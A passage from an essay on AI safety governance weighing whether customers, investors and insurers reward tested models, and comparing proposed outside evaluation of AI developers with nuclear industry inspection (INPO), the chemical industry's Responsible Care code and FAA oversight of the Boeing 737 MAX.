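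Developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so researchers can put pressure on them by threatening to leave. But Axios did not report why the OpenAI staff left. Resignations can also weaken a company's safety work, because the people who leave are those who care most about it.

Customers' reaction to the Astra decision was, if anything, discouraging. Some threatened to leave because OpenAI had withheld a model. But their complaints on social media may not represent the businesses that provide much of OpenAI's revenue, and subscribers who approved of the delay had less reason to post about it.

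In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, putting at risk a contract worth up to $200 million. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps, TechCrunch reported. The refusal hurt Anthropic's business with one very large customer but attracted many small ones. Those customers were responding to a dispute over how the government uses AI, however, so their choice is weak evidence of whether they would pay for a tested model.

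Investors have sent no clear signal either. Jackson reports signs that they reacted badly to talk about model safety in September. They may have feared accidents and lawsuits, or they may have feared slower growth. These fears would give firms opposite incentives on safety, and a fall in share prices doesn't show which one investors had. OpenAI put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News, so it accepted some financial delay. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares during the summer's incidents, so the cost of those incidents to the companies can't be measured in the usual way, from share prices.

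Insurers could reward testing with lower premiums, but they have no reason to examine how well a developer manages a risk that their policies exclude. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI.

The claim that buyers reward safety is still mostly an assumption, because there is very little evidence from contracts, which would be the most useful kind. There appear to be no published figures on how many business buyers require a government test, how much more they pay for a tested model, or how many left OpenAI or Anthropic after the incidents.

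### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors who barely competed

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant roughly every two years and give it a confidential rating. The chief executives learn each other's ratings, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of its peers.

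In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees considers INPO a success but gives much of the credit to the government regulator behind it. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top executives left.

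Financial incentives also helped. Nuclear operators insure each other through a mutual company, which takes INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums. Most operators were also local monopolies, so they could teach each other how to run reactors safely without losing customers.

AI developers, like nuclear companies, fear that one company's accident will bring restrictions on them all. But they lack most of the other conditions that supported safety in the nuclear industry. They compete for the same customers, no American regulator can routinely shut down a dangerous model, and no insurer sets their premiums by a common safety rating.

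In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to inspections similar to INPO's. Outside evaluators would get "ongoing, employee-like access", with their own offices, badges and laptops. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. INPO's history suggests such evaluators will need someone to appeal to when a company ignores them.

INPO also worked without publishing its ratings. Secrecy did less harm there because the regulator, the insurer and rival executives all knew enough to put pressure on a bad operator. AI companies' customers have no comparable group acting for them.

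### Chemicals: a code without penalties

A gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that its members had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside inspection, and the association did not expel members for ignoring the code.

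*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences such as size and type of business. It found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier to begin with, and the code seems to have let some of them share the reputation of cleaner firms without making the same effort.

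A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, was even less favourable. It found that plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other companies. The programme still helped its members. Barnett and King found that after it began, an accident at one chemical firm did less damage to the share prices of the others.

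The White House accord of September 2026 has the same main weakness, which is that it sets no penalties. It does require external auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at first. Their effect will depend on who sees their reports and what happens to a company that fails an audit. The accord's success will be harder to measure than Responsible Care's. King and Lenox could use emissions figures that American law required factories to report, but AI companies publish nothing as comparable or complete.

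### Aircraft: a regulator that relied on the manufacturer

Nick Reese, a former homeland security official, told the Associated Press that AI companies should judge success as airlines do, by going a long time without a crash. Aviation achieved its safety record under compulsory certification, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

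This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know about the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated and reported in 2020 that Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to describe the new software as a minor change. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who did checks for the FAA, and 39% of those who responded reported potential undue pressure.

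The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Taking more care beforehand would have cost far less, but Boeing's managers didn't do so because they underestimated the danger and could see what a delay would cost. An AI developer facing a rival's launch could make the same mistake, even if a disaster would ruin the company.

The 737 MAX is also a warning to supporters of an AI law, because the FAA had every legal power it needed to refuse a certificate but depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed. AI testers depend on developers in much the same way for details of training, safeguards and late changes to a model. AISI has one advantage over the FAA, which is that its own staff design and run its tests. A law that gave this work to verifiers paid by the developers could remove that advantage, unless the government kept enough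 experts to check for what the verifiers missed.
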